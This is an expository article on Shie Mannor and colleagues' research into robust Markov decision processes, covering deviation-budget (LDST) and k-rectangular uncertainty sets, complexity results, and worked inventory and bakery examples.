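# Shie Mannor's work on coupled and k-rectangular uncertainty in robust Markov decision processes

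## Why does Mannor say that standard robust MDPs are too conservative?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions with random outcomes. It has states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state after an action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the current state and possibly the history. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. People use MDPs in robotics, finance and healthcare, and they usually have to estimate the transition probabilities from limited data.

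A robust MDP accounts for estimation error by seeking the policy that does best when the probabilities and rewards are as bad as they could plausibly be. Since 2012, Shie Mannor (Technion, Israel, and NVIDIA Research), Ofir Mebel (Technion) and Huan Xu (National University of Singapore) have argued that the usual formulation guards against worst cases that almost never happen.

### The worst-case problem

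In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) simulated a shop that sells one product. The state is the number of items in stock, at most 20, and the action is how many to order that day. An item costs 5 and sells for 50. Holding n items costs 2n², and turning away n customers costs 7n². Ten customers come on an average day, but occasionally 20 come at once, which they call a "Rush".

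The full table of transition probabilities, one distribution over next states for each state and action, is the transition kernel. The shop's best point estimate of these probabilities and of the rewards is its nominal model, which here contains only ordinary demand. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ holds every parameter value that the shop thinks possible, so it includes the Rush as well. The robust problem is then

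$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{(p,r)\in\,\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $p$ and $r$ are the transition probabilities and rewards, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. It is common to read this as a game. The decision maker picks a policy, and an imagined opponent, "nature", answers with the worst parameters in the set.

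Mannor and Xu's (2019) tutorial, *Data-Driven Methods for Markov Decision Problems with Parameter Uncertainty*, explains that ignoring parameter error makes the policy suboptimal and typically leads the decision maker to expect too high a return from it. Mannor therefore objects to the shape of the uncertainty set, not to worst-case reasoning, which he and Xu recommend.

### The case for treating each state separately

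Most robust methods assume that the set is rectangular. In an sa-rectangular set nature chooses separately for each state-action pair:

$$\mathcal{U}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{U}_{s,a}.$$

In the shop, nature could choose one level of demand if the owner orders five items and a different level if the owner orders ten. An s-rectangular set is a product over states only, $\mathcal{U}=\prod_s\mathcal{U}_s$. Nature must then choose one demand for all possible orders at a given stock level, but it can still choose independently at each stock level. If the owner believes that a single unknown demand applies at all stock levels, the uncertainty set has neither form. The uncertainty is coupled, or non-rectangular, which means that nature's choice in one state limits its choices in others.

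Rectangularity has a large computational payoff. Suppose that only the transitions are uncertain and that the set is sa-rectangular. The worst-case value $v(s)$ of starting in state $s$ then satisfies the robust Bellman equation

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{U}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big\}.$$

It can be solved iteratively, starting from any guess for $v$. Each round finds, for every state and action, the distribution in $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ that puts the most weight on bad next states. It then picks the action in each state that does best against these distributions and uses the resulting values as the new guess. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. The method works because nature's separate choices always form an admissible kernel. With a coupled set, the worst choice in one state may rule out the worst choice in another, and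 the recursion then computes the value of a model that isn't in the set.

Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that for sets based on relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, solving the robust problem takes only a logarithmic factor more computation than solving an ordinary MDP. They also proved that it doesn't matter whether nature or the decision maker moves first, and that in the discounted infinite-horizon problem it doesn't matter whether nature fixes its choice once or changes it at every visit. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives matching results for s-rectangular sets that are compact and convex. The order of play is again irrelevant, and some optimal policy depends only on the current state, though it may have to randomize.

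Without rectangularity, most of this no longer holds. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that the general problem is strongly NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for it unless P = NP. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) restate the theorem in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*. In their version, when the uncertainty set is a non-rectangular polyhedron, it is hard even to decide whether the worst-case cost of one fixed policy exceeds a given number.

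A short proof that Grand-Clément adapts from earlier work shows why the worst case is hard to compute. A token moves among the n vertices of a directed graph, with no actions to choose. Nature sets the probabilities along the edges, and these must sum to one both out of each vertex and into it. The reward is 1 whenever the token is at its starting vertex, so nature minimizes the return by keeping it away for as long as possible. The constraint on incoming probabilities caps the average time between visits at n steps. Nature can achieve the lowest return that this cap permits if and only if the graph has a tour that visits every vertex exactly once. Computing the worst case would therefore determine whether such a tour exists, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem.

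Optimal policies also get more complicated. If a single unknown demand governs the whole shop, you can learn something about it from past sales, so a good policy may need to take them into account.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) showed that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular uncertainty sets are the only ones that stay tractable without any assumption on the rewards. Any other tractable approach therefore has to restrict the problem or change its rules.

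There is also a statistical argument for rectangular sets. Wiesemann and colleagues showed that if the uncertainty set is a confidence region that contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − β, then the robust policy achieves its computed worst-case return with at least that confidence. Enlarging the region until it is rectangular sacrifices some performance, but it preserves this guarantee and makes the problem tractable.

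### The critique

Mannor objects that the loss of performance can be very large. Mannor and colleagues wrote in 2012 that using a product set amounts to assuming that "all parameters take worst possible realization simultaneously", which rarely happens. Suppose there are 20 states, each of which deviates from its nominal parameters independently with probability 0.05. On average one state deviates, and the chance that four or more do is about 1.6%. A policy that is optimal against a product set is designed for the case in which all 20 deviate, which has probability 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶.

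The shop gives a feel for what this costs. Suppose, to keep the sums short, that an ordinary day brings exactly ten customers. An owner who starts each day with ten items makes 250 on an ordinary day, after paying to replace what was sold, and loses 450 in a Rush. With fifteen items the owner breaks even on an ordinary day and makes 50 in a Rush. If nature can pick the worse kind of day every time, the max-min choice is fifteen items, which guarantees a profit of zero. No other stock level guarantees more. But if a Rush comes on one day in twenty, ten items earn 215 a day on average and fifteen earn 2.50. Even if all we know is that at most five of the next 100 days will bring a Rush, ten items guarantee 21,500 over the period and fifteen still guarantee nothing. (The 2012 proposal is a limit of this kind, a deviation budget.)

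The calculation depends heavily on the states deviating independently. If one cause can push all 20 states off their nominal values together, the probability that they all deviate is 0.05, and preparing for it looks sensible. In the shop, demand on a given day doesn't depend on how much is on the shelf, so independence between stock levels would be a strange assumption. A long run of Rushes is unlikely because demand is independent between days.

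A product set expresses independence only in the sense that it includes every possible combination. Grand-Clément notes that a random vector with independent components has a rectangular support, meaning that the set of all *possible* combinations is a product. The *likely* combinations fill a rounder region. Li and colleagues point out that, with plenty of data, the smallest confidence sets for the transition kernel are ellipsoids around the maximum likelihood estimate, which are not rectangular. An ellipsoid limits a weighted sum of squared errors over the whole kernel, so a large error in one state leaves less room for error in the others. Coupling therefore arises in ordinary estimation problems, even when no one has identified a cause, such as a storm or a crowd, that links the states.

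Li and colleagues explain that value iteration on such a set solves the problem for its rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The answer is only a bound on the true worst case, and the resulting policy is over-cautious. The token on the graph shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose there are five vertices, with an edge from each to every other, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under the coupled set, the worst nature can do is make the token tour all five vertices, which gives a return of 2.44. The hull drops the constraint on incoming probabilities, so nature can move the token back and forth between two other vertices forever, and the worst-case return falls to 1.

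### The volume argument

A later paper from Mannor's group, *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), makes the critique geometrically. It compares a ball around the nominal kernel with the smallest rectangular set that contains the ball. The fraction of the rectangular set's volume that the ball fills shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. If each state has one uncertain parameter, the rectangular set is a cube. The ball fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 52% in three and about 0.25% in ten. In ten dimensions, nearly all of the cube's volume is therefore towards its corners, where many parameters are far from their nominal values at once. Kumar and colleagues conclude that rectangular robust MDPs are "overly conservative".

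This is suggestive, but the conclusion doesn't follow from volume alone, because a set with much more volume may contain only slightly more probability. Suppose the ten errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A ball that contains the truth with probability 95% has radius 4.28. The cube around it has 400 times the volume but adds only the remaining 5% of the probability. One could instead use a smaller cube with half-width 2.80, which also contains the truth with probability 95% and has about six times the volume of the ball.

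More importantly, caution depends on how far the return falls at the worst point of the set, not on either of these quantities. To a first approximation, the fall is a weighted sum of the errors, with weights that depend on the policy and the rewards. The table shows two extreme cases for the normal example.

| Uncertainty set | Chance of containing the truth | Volume (ball = 1) | Worst loss if all ten errors count equally | Worst loss if only one error counts |
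|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, radius 4.28 | 95% | 1 | 13.5 | 4.28 |
| Cube around the ball | 99.98% | 400 | 42.8 | 4.28 |
| Smaller cube, half-width 2.80 | 95% | 6 | 28.0 | 2.80 |

When all ten errors matter, the critique is well supported, because even the smaller cube doubles the worst loss. When only one matters, the worst loss in the larger cube is no greater than in the ball, and in the smaller cube it is lower. Coupling therefore helps most when a policy's return depends on many uncertain states, and may not help at all when the policy spends nearly all its time in a single state.

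Some of the caution can also be removed without giving up rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, gives an example with two actions, two outcomes worth 50 and 100, and one unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9 that works in opposite directions for the two actions. If nature sees the action before it chooses the probability, the decision maker can count on only 55. If nature has to choose without seeing the action, as is usual with s-rectangular sets, the decision maker can count on 75. Nilim and El Ghaoui had earlier blamed overly conservative policies on interval bounds for the individual probabilities, and proposed a better-shaped set for each state and action. This reduces caution within a state, but neither fix removes the assumption Mannor attacks, which is that all states can be at their worst together.

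### Why not use probabilities directly?

The product set ignores how unlikely some combinations of parameters are. Putting a distribution on the parameters can account for this. Bayesian methods use a prior. Chance-constrained methods look for a return that the policy will reach with, say, 95% probability over the unknown parameters. Distributionally robust methods require only a family of possible distributions. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* defines this family using nested sets, each with its own confidence level.

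Mannor and colleagues passed over all of these in 2012 because each needs prior information about the distribution of the parameters. Mannor had already worked on two of them, the chance-constrained approach with Erick Delage and the distributionally robust one with Xu. He and his colleagues wanted a model that, like the standard one, needs only a nominal value and a range for each state, plus some limit on how much can go wrong in total. Choosing that limit still involves probabilities, since the 20-state calculation requires a figure for how often a state deviates.

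## What changes if only a limited number of parameters can go wrong?

The limit that Mannor and colleagues chose in 2012 is a simple count. In their Lightning Does Not Strike Twice (LDST) model, nature may move the parameters of at most D states away from their nominal values, where D is the deviation budget. Each state $s$ still has its own set $\mathcal{U}_s$ of possible transition probabilities and rewards, which includes the nominal pair $(p_s^0,r_s^0)$. The product $\mathcal{U}=\prod_s\mathcal{U}_s$ is the rectangular set of the usual method, and LDST keeps only part of it:

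$$\mathcal{U}_D=\Big\{(p,r)\in\mathcal{U}\ :\ \sum_{s}\mathbf{1}\big[(p_s,r_s)\neq(p_s^0,r_s^0)\big]\le D\Big\}.$$

The sum counts the states whose parameters differ from their nominal values. With D = 0 the problem is an ordinary MDP, and with D equal to the number of states the uncertainty set is the full product set. For values in between, suppose there are three states with one uncertain parameter each, so that the product set is a box around the nominal point. With D = 1, the set $\mathcal{U}_D$ consists of three line segments that cross at the nominal point. With D = 2, it consists of three rectangles. Both sets leave out the corners of the box, where all three parameters are wrong at once.

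In *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) trace the idea of a budget on how many parameters can go wrong to Bertsimas and Sim, who had used such budgets in general robust optimization.

### How large does the budget need to be?

Suppose the states deviate independently, state $s$ with probability $\alpha_s$, and let $\mu=\sum_s\alpha_s$ be the expected number of deviations. Theorem 1 of the LDST paper says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of deviating states is no more than

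$$\mu+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\,\mu}{\ln(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

If 100 states each deviate with probability 0.02, then $\mu=2$ and the formula gives 6.6 for 95% confidence, so at most six states deviate at that confidence level. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random variables, gives the same expression. The bound is slightly loose here, since an exact binomial calculation shows that at most five states deviate in 98.5% of cases and at most four in 94.9%. With 10,000 states and the same probability, the bound is 235 deviations, or 2.4% of the states instead of 6%, so larger problems need a smaller budget relative to their size.

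Like the earlier 20-state calculation, this one assumes that states deviate independently. Suppose instead that a common cause occurs with probability 0.1 and makes 20 of the 100 states, picked at random, deviate. Each state still deviates with probability 0.02 and the average number of deviations is still two, but a budget of six now fails 10% of the time, as does any other budget below 20. The theorem doesn't reveal this because the individual probabilities $\alpha_s$ are the same in both cases.

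### Why value iteration can't use the budget

Ordinary robust value iteration on a coupled set solves the problem for the set's rectangular hull. If the budget D is at least 1, any single state may take any parameters in its $\mathcal{U}_s$, so the hull of $\mathcal{U}_D$ is the full product set. The coupling therefore has no effect on the resulting policy, which is the same for a budget of 1 as for a budget of 100.

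So LDST needs different algorithms. Whether efficient ones exist turns out to depend on when nature has to make up its mind.

### If nature commits in advance

In the non-adaptive version, nature sees the policy and then picks the deviating states and their parameters once. The decision maker never learns which states deviate. Mannor and colleagues proved this problem NP-hard by reduction from vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether some c vertices of a graph touch all of its edges. It stays hard even when every $\mathcal{U}_s$ is a line segment, so that nature's only choice within a state is how far to move along it.

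Some deviations do damage only in combination, as a simplified version of a construction from Wu and colleagues shows. The MDP has one state for each edge of a graph and one for each vertex. The process starts in a random edge state, and under the nominal parameters every state leads straight to a reward of 1. Nature can redirect an edge state to either endpoint of that edge, and it can make a vertex state lead to a reward of 0. Neither deviation lowers the return on its own. To bring the expected return down to zero, nature has to redirect all m edge states and change the reward for every vertex in a vertex cover, a set of vertices that touches every edge. With a budget of m + c deviations, it can do so exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of size c. For a triangle, a budget of five is enough, while a budget of four leaves a return of 1/3.

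As with the token on the graph, there are no actions to choose between, and finding the worst case is already the hard part.

If only the rewards are uncertain, the interaction disappears, because a wrong reward in one state doesn't change how often the process visits another. Let $x(s,a)$ be the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits state $s$ and takes action $a$. A deviation in state $s$ then costs at most

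$$\ell_s(x)=\max_{r_s\in\,\mathcal{U}_s}\ \sum_a x(s,a)\,\big(r^0(s,a)-r(s,a)\big),$$

and nature's best reply is to take the D states with the largest losses. Mannor and colleagues proved that an optimal policy can be found in polynomial time in this case, as long as it's easy to minimize a linear function over each $\mathcal{U}_s$. The method starts from the standard linear program for an ordinary MDP and adds a constraint for every group of states that nature might attack. With 100 states and D = 6 there are about 1.2 billion groups of six. Nobody has to list them, though. For any candidate policy, sorting the losses immediately gives the most damaging group, and there are general algorithms for linear programs that need only this.

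However, the policy may have to randomize. Wu and colleagues give an example in which two actions lead to two different final states, each worth 1, and nature can reduce one of them to 0. A deterministic policy guarantees 0, because nature can reduce the state it leads to, while choosing the action by a coin toss guarantees 1/2. They proved that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with two stages and a single deviating reward. Roughly, the policy has to spread its probability evenly over the final states so that no single loss is large, and doing this without randomizing is a packing problem.

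That matters in practice because people won't accept a randomized policy in some settings. Wu and colleagues mention medical treatment, where choosing at random could raise questions of liability, and self-driving cars, which pedestrians need to be able to predict. For the two-stage problem, they give an efficient algorithm that guarantees roughly a fifth of the optimal worst-case return, and in their experiments it achieved at least 91%. But when transitions are uncertain, even for D = 2, it's NP-hard to decide whether any deterministic policy guarantees a return above zero, which rules out approximation algorithms of this kind unless P = NP.

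### If nature decides along the way

In the adaptive version, nature makes its choices during the run. At each stage the decision maker picks an action, nature picks the parameters for that stage, and the decision maker then sees whether they deviated. That last assumption is plausible if a deviation is a storm, but less so if it is a small shift in the odds. The budget now limits how many stages can deviate, not how many states, so a state can deviate on one visit but not on the next. Theorem 4 extends the earlier guarantee to this version. For example, if each of 100 stages deviates independently with probability 0.02, then with 95% confidence at most six do.

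Either version can be the more pessimistic one, depending on the problem. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, nature has one deviation, and a deviation cuts the reward in a state from 10 to 0. If nature has to commit in advance, it can lower the expected reward only to 5. An adaptive nature chooses after the state is reached, so it can lower the expected reward to 0. But if the process spends ten stages in the same state, a committed nature can use its one deviation to remove the reward at all ten stages, while an adaptive nature can remove it at only one.

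The adaptive version is tractable, even when transitions and rewards are both uncertain. It can be solved by state augmentation, which adds a summary of the past to the state so that step-by-step computation works again. Here the summary is the remaining budget $d$. (In 2016 Mannor, Mebel and Xu extended this method to k-rectangular sets.) Let $v_t(s,d)$ be the return that the decision maker can guarantee from stage $t$ onwards, starting in state $s$, if nature can still deviate $d$ times. After the last stage $T$, there is no further return, so $v_{T+1}=0$.

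If nature holds back at this stage, it keeps its budget, and action $a$ is worth

$$h_t(s,d,a)=r^0(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p^0(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s',d).$$

If nature spends one deviation now, the same action is worth only

$$k_t(s,d,a)=\min_{(p,r)\in\,\mathcal{U}_s}\Big\{r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s',d-1)\Big\}.$$

Nature goes for the lower of the two, and the decision maker picks the action for which that lower value is highest. This is the recursion of Theorem 5 for $d\ge 1$:

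$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\ \min\big\{h_t(s,d,a),\ k_t(s,d,a)\big\}.$$

When $d=0$ nature can only hold back, and the problem is an ordinary MDP from then on.

To prove this, Mannor and colleagues turn the problem into a game with 2T moves. On odd moves the decision maker chooses an action $a$ at position $(s,d)$, and the game passes to $(s,d,a)$. On even moves nature either uses the nominal parameters, which leaves $d$ unchanged, or picks any others in $\mathcal{U}_s$, which lowers $d$ by one. Both players see the whole position, so working backwards from the end gives each of them a best reply to the other. The decision maker's strategy in this equilibrium is the policy from the recursion. Grand-Clément points out that the sets $\mathcal{U}_s$ don't have to be convex here, because nature moves after seeing the action.

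The running time is $O\big(TD|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|(|\mathcal{S}|+M)\big)$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $M$ is the time needed for one inner minimization over $\mathcal{U}_s$. This is about $D$ times as long as the rectangular problem takes.

### A three-day example

Suppose that on each of three days you can choose a safe action with a reward of 6 or a risky one with a reward of 10, which drops to 0 if nature deviates. There's only one state, so the recursion depends only on the days left and the remaining budget. The table gives the guaranteed total reward and the best action for today.

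| Days left | No deviations left | One left | Two or more left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, risky | 6, safe | 6, safe |
| 2 | 20, risky | 12, safe | 12, safe |
| 3 | 30, risky | 20, risky | 18, safe |

The 20 in the table is the value with three days and one deviation left. Playing safe today gives 6 + 12 = 18. If you take the risk and the deviation happens today, you get nothing today but 20 over the next two days, because no deviations are left. If it doesn't happen today, you get 10 today and 12 afterwards, for a total of 22. The worse of these two totals is 20, which is more than 18, so the risk is worth taking. The policy for D = 1 is then to take the risk on day one, keep taking it if the deviation has happened, and otherwise play safe for the last two days.

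A rectangular set corresponds to the last column, where the guarantee is 18. The gain of 2 grows with the horizon. Over 100 days with a budget of five, the best guarantee is 950, compared with 600 for a policy that always plays safe.

Taking the risk every day also guarantees 20 when D = 1. The LDST policy improves on that only if day one goes well, when it secures 22 but gives up the chance of 30. If deviations are independent, there's no reason to become more careful after a good day. If the chance of a deviation is 0.05 each day, taking the risk every day earns 28.50 on average, the LDST policy earns 21.85 and playing safe earns 18. The LDST policy behaves as if a deviation that hasn't happened yet is still coming and a second one is impossible, which is right against an opponent with a fixed budget but wrong when deviations are independent.

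### Longer horizons and smaller deviations

For discounted problems that go on forever, Mannor and colleagues consider two kinds of budget. One allows D deviations in total, so the remaining budget is still a whole number and the same augmentation works. In Grand-Clément's version of this case, an optimal policy depends only on the current state and the number of deviations so far.

A fixed total is an awkward assumption over an infinite horizon, though, because deviations that keep occurring at a steady rate will eventually exceed any budget. The other option is to discount the deviations as well:

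$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\beta^{t-1}\,\mathbf{1}\big[(p_t,r_t)\neq(p_t^0,r_t^0)\big]\le D.$$

A remaining budget of $d$, measured from the next stage, becomes $d/\beta$ if nature does not deviate and $(d-1)/\beta$ if it does. The budget therefore grows during stages without a deviation. With $\beta=0.9$ and $D=1.5$, nature can deviate at stage 1 and then not again until stage 8. Since the remaining budget is no longer a whole number, the algorithm has to round it to a grid.

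A more basic problem is that counting deviations treats small and large errors alike. If the nominal values are estimated from data, nearly all of them will be slightly wrong. Under a strict count, every state then deviates, and only the full product set contains the true parameters. Mannor and colleagues therefore allow fractional deviations. If nature moves a state's parameters 30% of the way from their nominal values to the edge of $\mathcal{U}_s$, that counts as 0.3 of a deviation. The algorithm again works on a grid, so its answer is approximate.

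Theorem 6 extends the probabilistic guarantee to this case, provided the sizes of the deviations are independent across stages. Suppose each of 100 stages is off by 5% of the permitted range on average. With 95% confidence, the deviations add up to less than 11.6, whereas a plain count of deviating stages could reach 100. Adding up the sizes seems to fit estimation error better than the original count, although errors estimated from the same data may well not be independent.

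### The inventory simulation

The paper's only experiment uses the shop with its occasional Rushes. Mannor and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs of 100 days each. A Rush occurred independently each day with a fixed probability, and they tried three values of this probability. For each value, they compared adaptive LDST policies with budgets from zero (the nominal policy) to 100 (the fully cautious one). Their benchmark was the policy that is optimal for someone who knows the true probability of a Rush.

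With a well-chosen budget, such as the expected number of Rushes, the LDST policy did about as well as this benchmark, while the nominal and fully cautious policies did worse. So, at least in this shop, the odd behaviour in the three-day example need not worsen average performance much over a longer run.

This is an easy test, however. The problem is small, and the uncertainty set for each day contains only ordinary demand and a Rush, which are also the only two things that happen in the simulation. The Rushes are independent, as Theorem 4 requires. Setting the budget to the expected number of Rushes requires knowing how often they occur, and an owner who knew that could include them in an ordinary MDP and compute the optimal policy directly. A harder test would have Rushes that come in clusters, or bad days of a kind that the owner hadn't thought of.

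## What is a k-rectangular uncertainty set, and when can it be used?

State augmentation works for the adaptive LDST model because a single number, the remaining budget, summarizes everything about nature's past choices that still matters. In *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2016) looked for other coupled sets that allow an equally compact summary. They called this a first attempt to find sets that avoid over-caution but remain tractable. They require that nature's past choices leave only a limited number of different sets of possibilities for the rest of the problem.

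### The definition, step by step

Write $u_s=(p_s,r_s)$ for the parameters of state $s$, and $u_G$ for the parameters of a whole group of states $G$. The projection of the uncertainty set onto $G$ contains every value that these parameters can take when we know nothing about the other states:

$$\mathcal{U}_G=\{u_G : u\in\mathcal{U}\}.$$

Now suppose we have learned the parameters of the states in $G$ and want to know what is still possible in another group, $F$. The conditional projection gives the answer:

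$$\mathcal{U}_F(u_G)=\{w_F : w\in\mathcal{U},\ w_G=u_G\}.$$

Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, interpret this geometrically. Fixing $u_G$ selects a slice of the uncertainty set, and the slice contains the values still possible for the other states.

Different observations can leave the same slice. The set $\mathcal{U}$ is k-rectangular if no group $F$ has more than k different ones:

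$$\big|\{\mathcal{U}_F(u_G) : G\subseteq\mathcal{S}\setminus F,\ u_G\in\mathcal{U}_G\}\big|\le k\quad\text{for every } F\subseteq\mathcal{S}.$$

The group $G$ may be empty, in which case we have observed nothing and the conditional projection is the ordinary one.

k is the number of different *sets* of models that can remain possible after observations, not the number of possible models. The table shows this for two states, each with one uncertain number that lies between −1 and 1 and has a nominal value of 0.

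| Uncertainty set | Models in the set | What can be left for the second state | Smallest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (s-rectangular) | Infinitely many | Always the whole interval | 1 |
| Cross (at most one number differs from 0) | Infinitely many | The whole interval, or only 0 | 2 |
| The points (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 2 | Both values, only −1, or only 1 | 3 |
| Disc | Infinitely many | An interval whose length depends on the first number | No finite k |

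Every s-rectangular set has k = 1, because nature's choice in one state never restricts its choices in the others. The cross is the LDST set with D = 1. For a general budget D, if $j$ of the observed states have deviated, at most $D-j$ of the rest can still do so. The remaining budget can take D + 1 values, from 0 to D, so k = D + 1. (With fewer than 2D states, k is smaller, because some of these values cannot occur or allow the same choices in the remaining states.) Ou and Bi at one point describe k-rectangularity as a cap of k on the number of deviations. This is slightly inaccurate even for LDST, where the cap is D, and other k-rectangular sets need not have a nominal model to deviate from.

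### Which sets qualify?

The disc fails because a compact convex set can't have a finite k unless it is s-rectangular. Once the parameters of one state are observed, the remaining parameters lie in a slice of the uncertainty set. If the set is convex, the maximum of any linear function over this slice is a concave function of the observed parameters. With finitely many different slices, this maximum can take only finitely many values. A concave function with finitely many values must be constant, except perhaps for a drop at the edge of its domain, and compactness rules that out. So all the slices extend equally far in every direction, which means they are the same set. Repeating the argument for each state shows that the uncertainty set is a product.

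This excludes ellipsoidal confidence sets, which were a main reason to want coupled sets and can only be approximated. A ball, for example, limits the total squared error. Suppose we divide that limit into 1,000 units and round each state's squared error down to a whole number of units. The unused part of the limit is then a whole number from 0 to 1,000, so k is at most 1,001. Over 100 stages, the rounding allows less than 100 extra units of squared error, so the radius grows by at most 5%.

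One can also build new k-rectangular sets from old ones. Suppose one set has at most k different conditional projections and another has at most l.

- If the two sets concern separate groups of states, their Cartesian product has at most kl. For example, three regions with a budget of two storms each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, whereas a single budget of six storms gives 7.
- Their union has at most kl + k + l, because each set contributes either one of its conditional projections or, if the observations have ruled it out, nothing.
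- Their intersection again has a finite number, since there are finitely many groups of states to observe and at most kl pairs of slices for each.
- A Minkowski average contains every blend, in fixed proportions, of a model from one set and a model from the other. It also keeps the number finite, but my bound of the same kind is much weaker, at $2^{kl}-1$.

### Solving the problem

Suppose there are $T$ stages and no state can occur at more than one of them. Let $F_t$ be the set of states at stage $t$ or later. When the process reaches a state $s$ at stage $t$, the decision maker has seen nature's choices in all the states visited so far, and these choices narrow the possible parameters for $F_t$ to a set $x$. The augmented state is the pair $(s,x)$. Each $s$ has at most $k$ possible values of $x$, so the augmented state space is at most $k$ times as large as the original.

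The order of play is the same as in adaptive LDST. Nature now picks its parameters $(p,r)$ from $x_s$, the projection of $x$ onto the current state, and the decision maker then replaces $x$ with its own slice, $x'=x_{F_{t+1}}(p,r)$. There's no need to keep the earlier observations, because conditioning on them first and on the new one afterwards gives the same set as conditioning on all of them at once. The recursion is therefore

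$$v_t(s,x)=\max_a\ \inf_{(p,r)\in x_s}\Big\{r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s',x')\Big\},$$

with $v_{T+1}=0$. Here $x'$ depends on $(p,r)$, so nature has to weigh the damage it can do now against the options it keeps for later.

The infimum can be computed by grouping nature's choices by the $x'$ they lead to. There are at most k groups, and within a group the values $v_{t+1}(s',x')$ are fixed, so the expression in braces is linear in $p$ and $r$. The whole problem then takes at most $k^2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ minimizations of a linear function. In LDST there are two groups, nominal and deviating, which correspond to the two terms of its recursion. The method is fast only if k is small and it's easy to minimize a linear function over each group.

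### A bakery with three possible seasons

Suppose a bakery decides each morning how many loaves to bake, and every loaf too many or too few costs 1. The season is quiet (4 to 10 customers a day), normal (8 to 14) or busy (12 to 18), and it doesn't change. Each day's demand can be anything within the season's range. The days are the states, and the uncertainty set is a union of three rectangular sets, one for each season.

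The rectangular hull allows any demand from 4 to 18 on any day. The baker's best policy against it is to bake 11 loaves every day, which can cost 7 a day. With the coupled set, each day's demand may rule out some seasons. The table shows the recursion for two days, with 11 loaves baked on the first.

| Demand on day one | Seasons left | Highest cost on day one | Highest cost on day two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
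| 4–7 | Quiet | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 8–10 | Quiet or normal | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 11 | Normal | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12–14 | Normal or busy | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 15–18 | Busy | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The figures for day two assume that the baker aims for the middle of the remaining range. If only the quiet season is left, for instance, baking seven loaves costs at most 3. Nature can impose a cost of 7 on day one only by revealing the season, so the baker can guarantee a total cost of at most 10 over two days, compared with 14 under the hull. Over 30 days, the totals are 94 and 210.

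Baking 11 loaves every day would still risk a cost of 210, because demand in a quiet season could be 4 every day. The gain comes entirely from responding to past demand. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, note that k-rectangular problems require history-dependent policies in general. In this example, the only history the policy needs is the list of seasons that are still possible.

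### How large can k get?

In the bakery, k is 6, counting the five sets of seasons in the table and the set of all three seasons before the first day. For a union of l rectangular sets, k can be as high as $2^l-1$, because observations may leave any non-empty combination of the l scenarios possible. k reaches this maximum if, for example, each scenario has its own state in which an observation can rule out that scenario and no other. The maximum is 7 for three scenarios and more than a million for twenty.

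Some unions give far fewer combinations. The bakery's seasons can be ordered so that both ends of the demand range rise from one season to the next. The seasons that fit past demand are then always consecutive, so l seasons give at most l(l + 1)/2 combinations, or 210 for twenty seasons.

Any finite list of models is k-rectangular for some finite k, because it is a union of single points, each of which is trivially rectangular. Knowing only that k is finite is therefore not very useful. It must also be small enough to compute with, which depends on how much the observations overlap between scenarios.

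### Does the decision maker see enough?

The baker can update $x$ because demand is visible. In general, the decision maker has to see the transition probabilities that nature chose to update $x$, and the next state is only one random draw from them. A decision maker who sees only the next state usually can't compute $x$ or follow the policy.

Mannor and colleagues responded to this in 2012, for deviations. Sometimes an external signal reveals the deviation, such as a storm for a helicopter crew, or a market crash or bankruptcy for an investor. Without a signal, the decision maker can still recognize a deviation if it leads to outcomes that are nearly impossible under the nominal model. In their inventory simulation, ordinary demand follows a Poisson distribution with mean 10, so 20 or more customers come on only 0.35% of ordinary days. They suggest counting every such day as a deviation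 and allowing nature one or two extra deviations. That seems about right for the shop, since over 100 ordinary days the chance of more than one false alarm is about 5%, and of more than two about 0.5%.

The reply is much weaker when a deviation only moderately shifts the odds. Suppose the rewards in the three-day example with one deviation are noisy, with averages of 10 and 0, and the decision maker misses a deviation on day one. Under the LDST policy, the decision maker then plays safe on the other two days, for an expected total of 0 + 6 + 6 = 12. This is less than both the guaranteed 20 and the 18 from playing safe every day.

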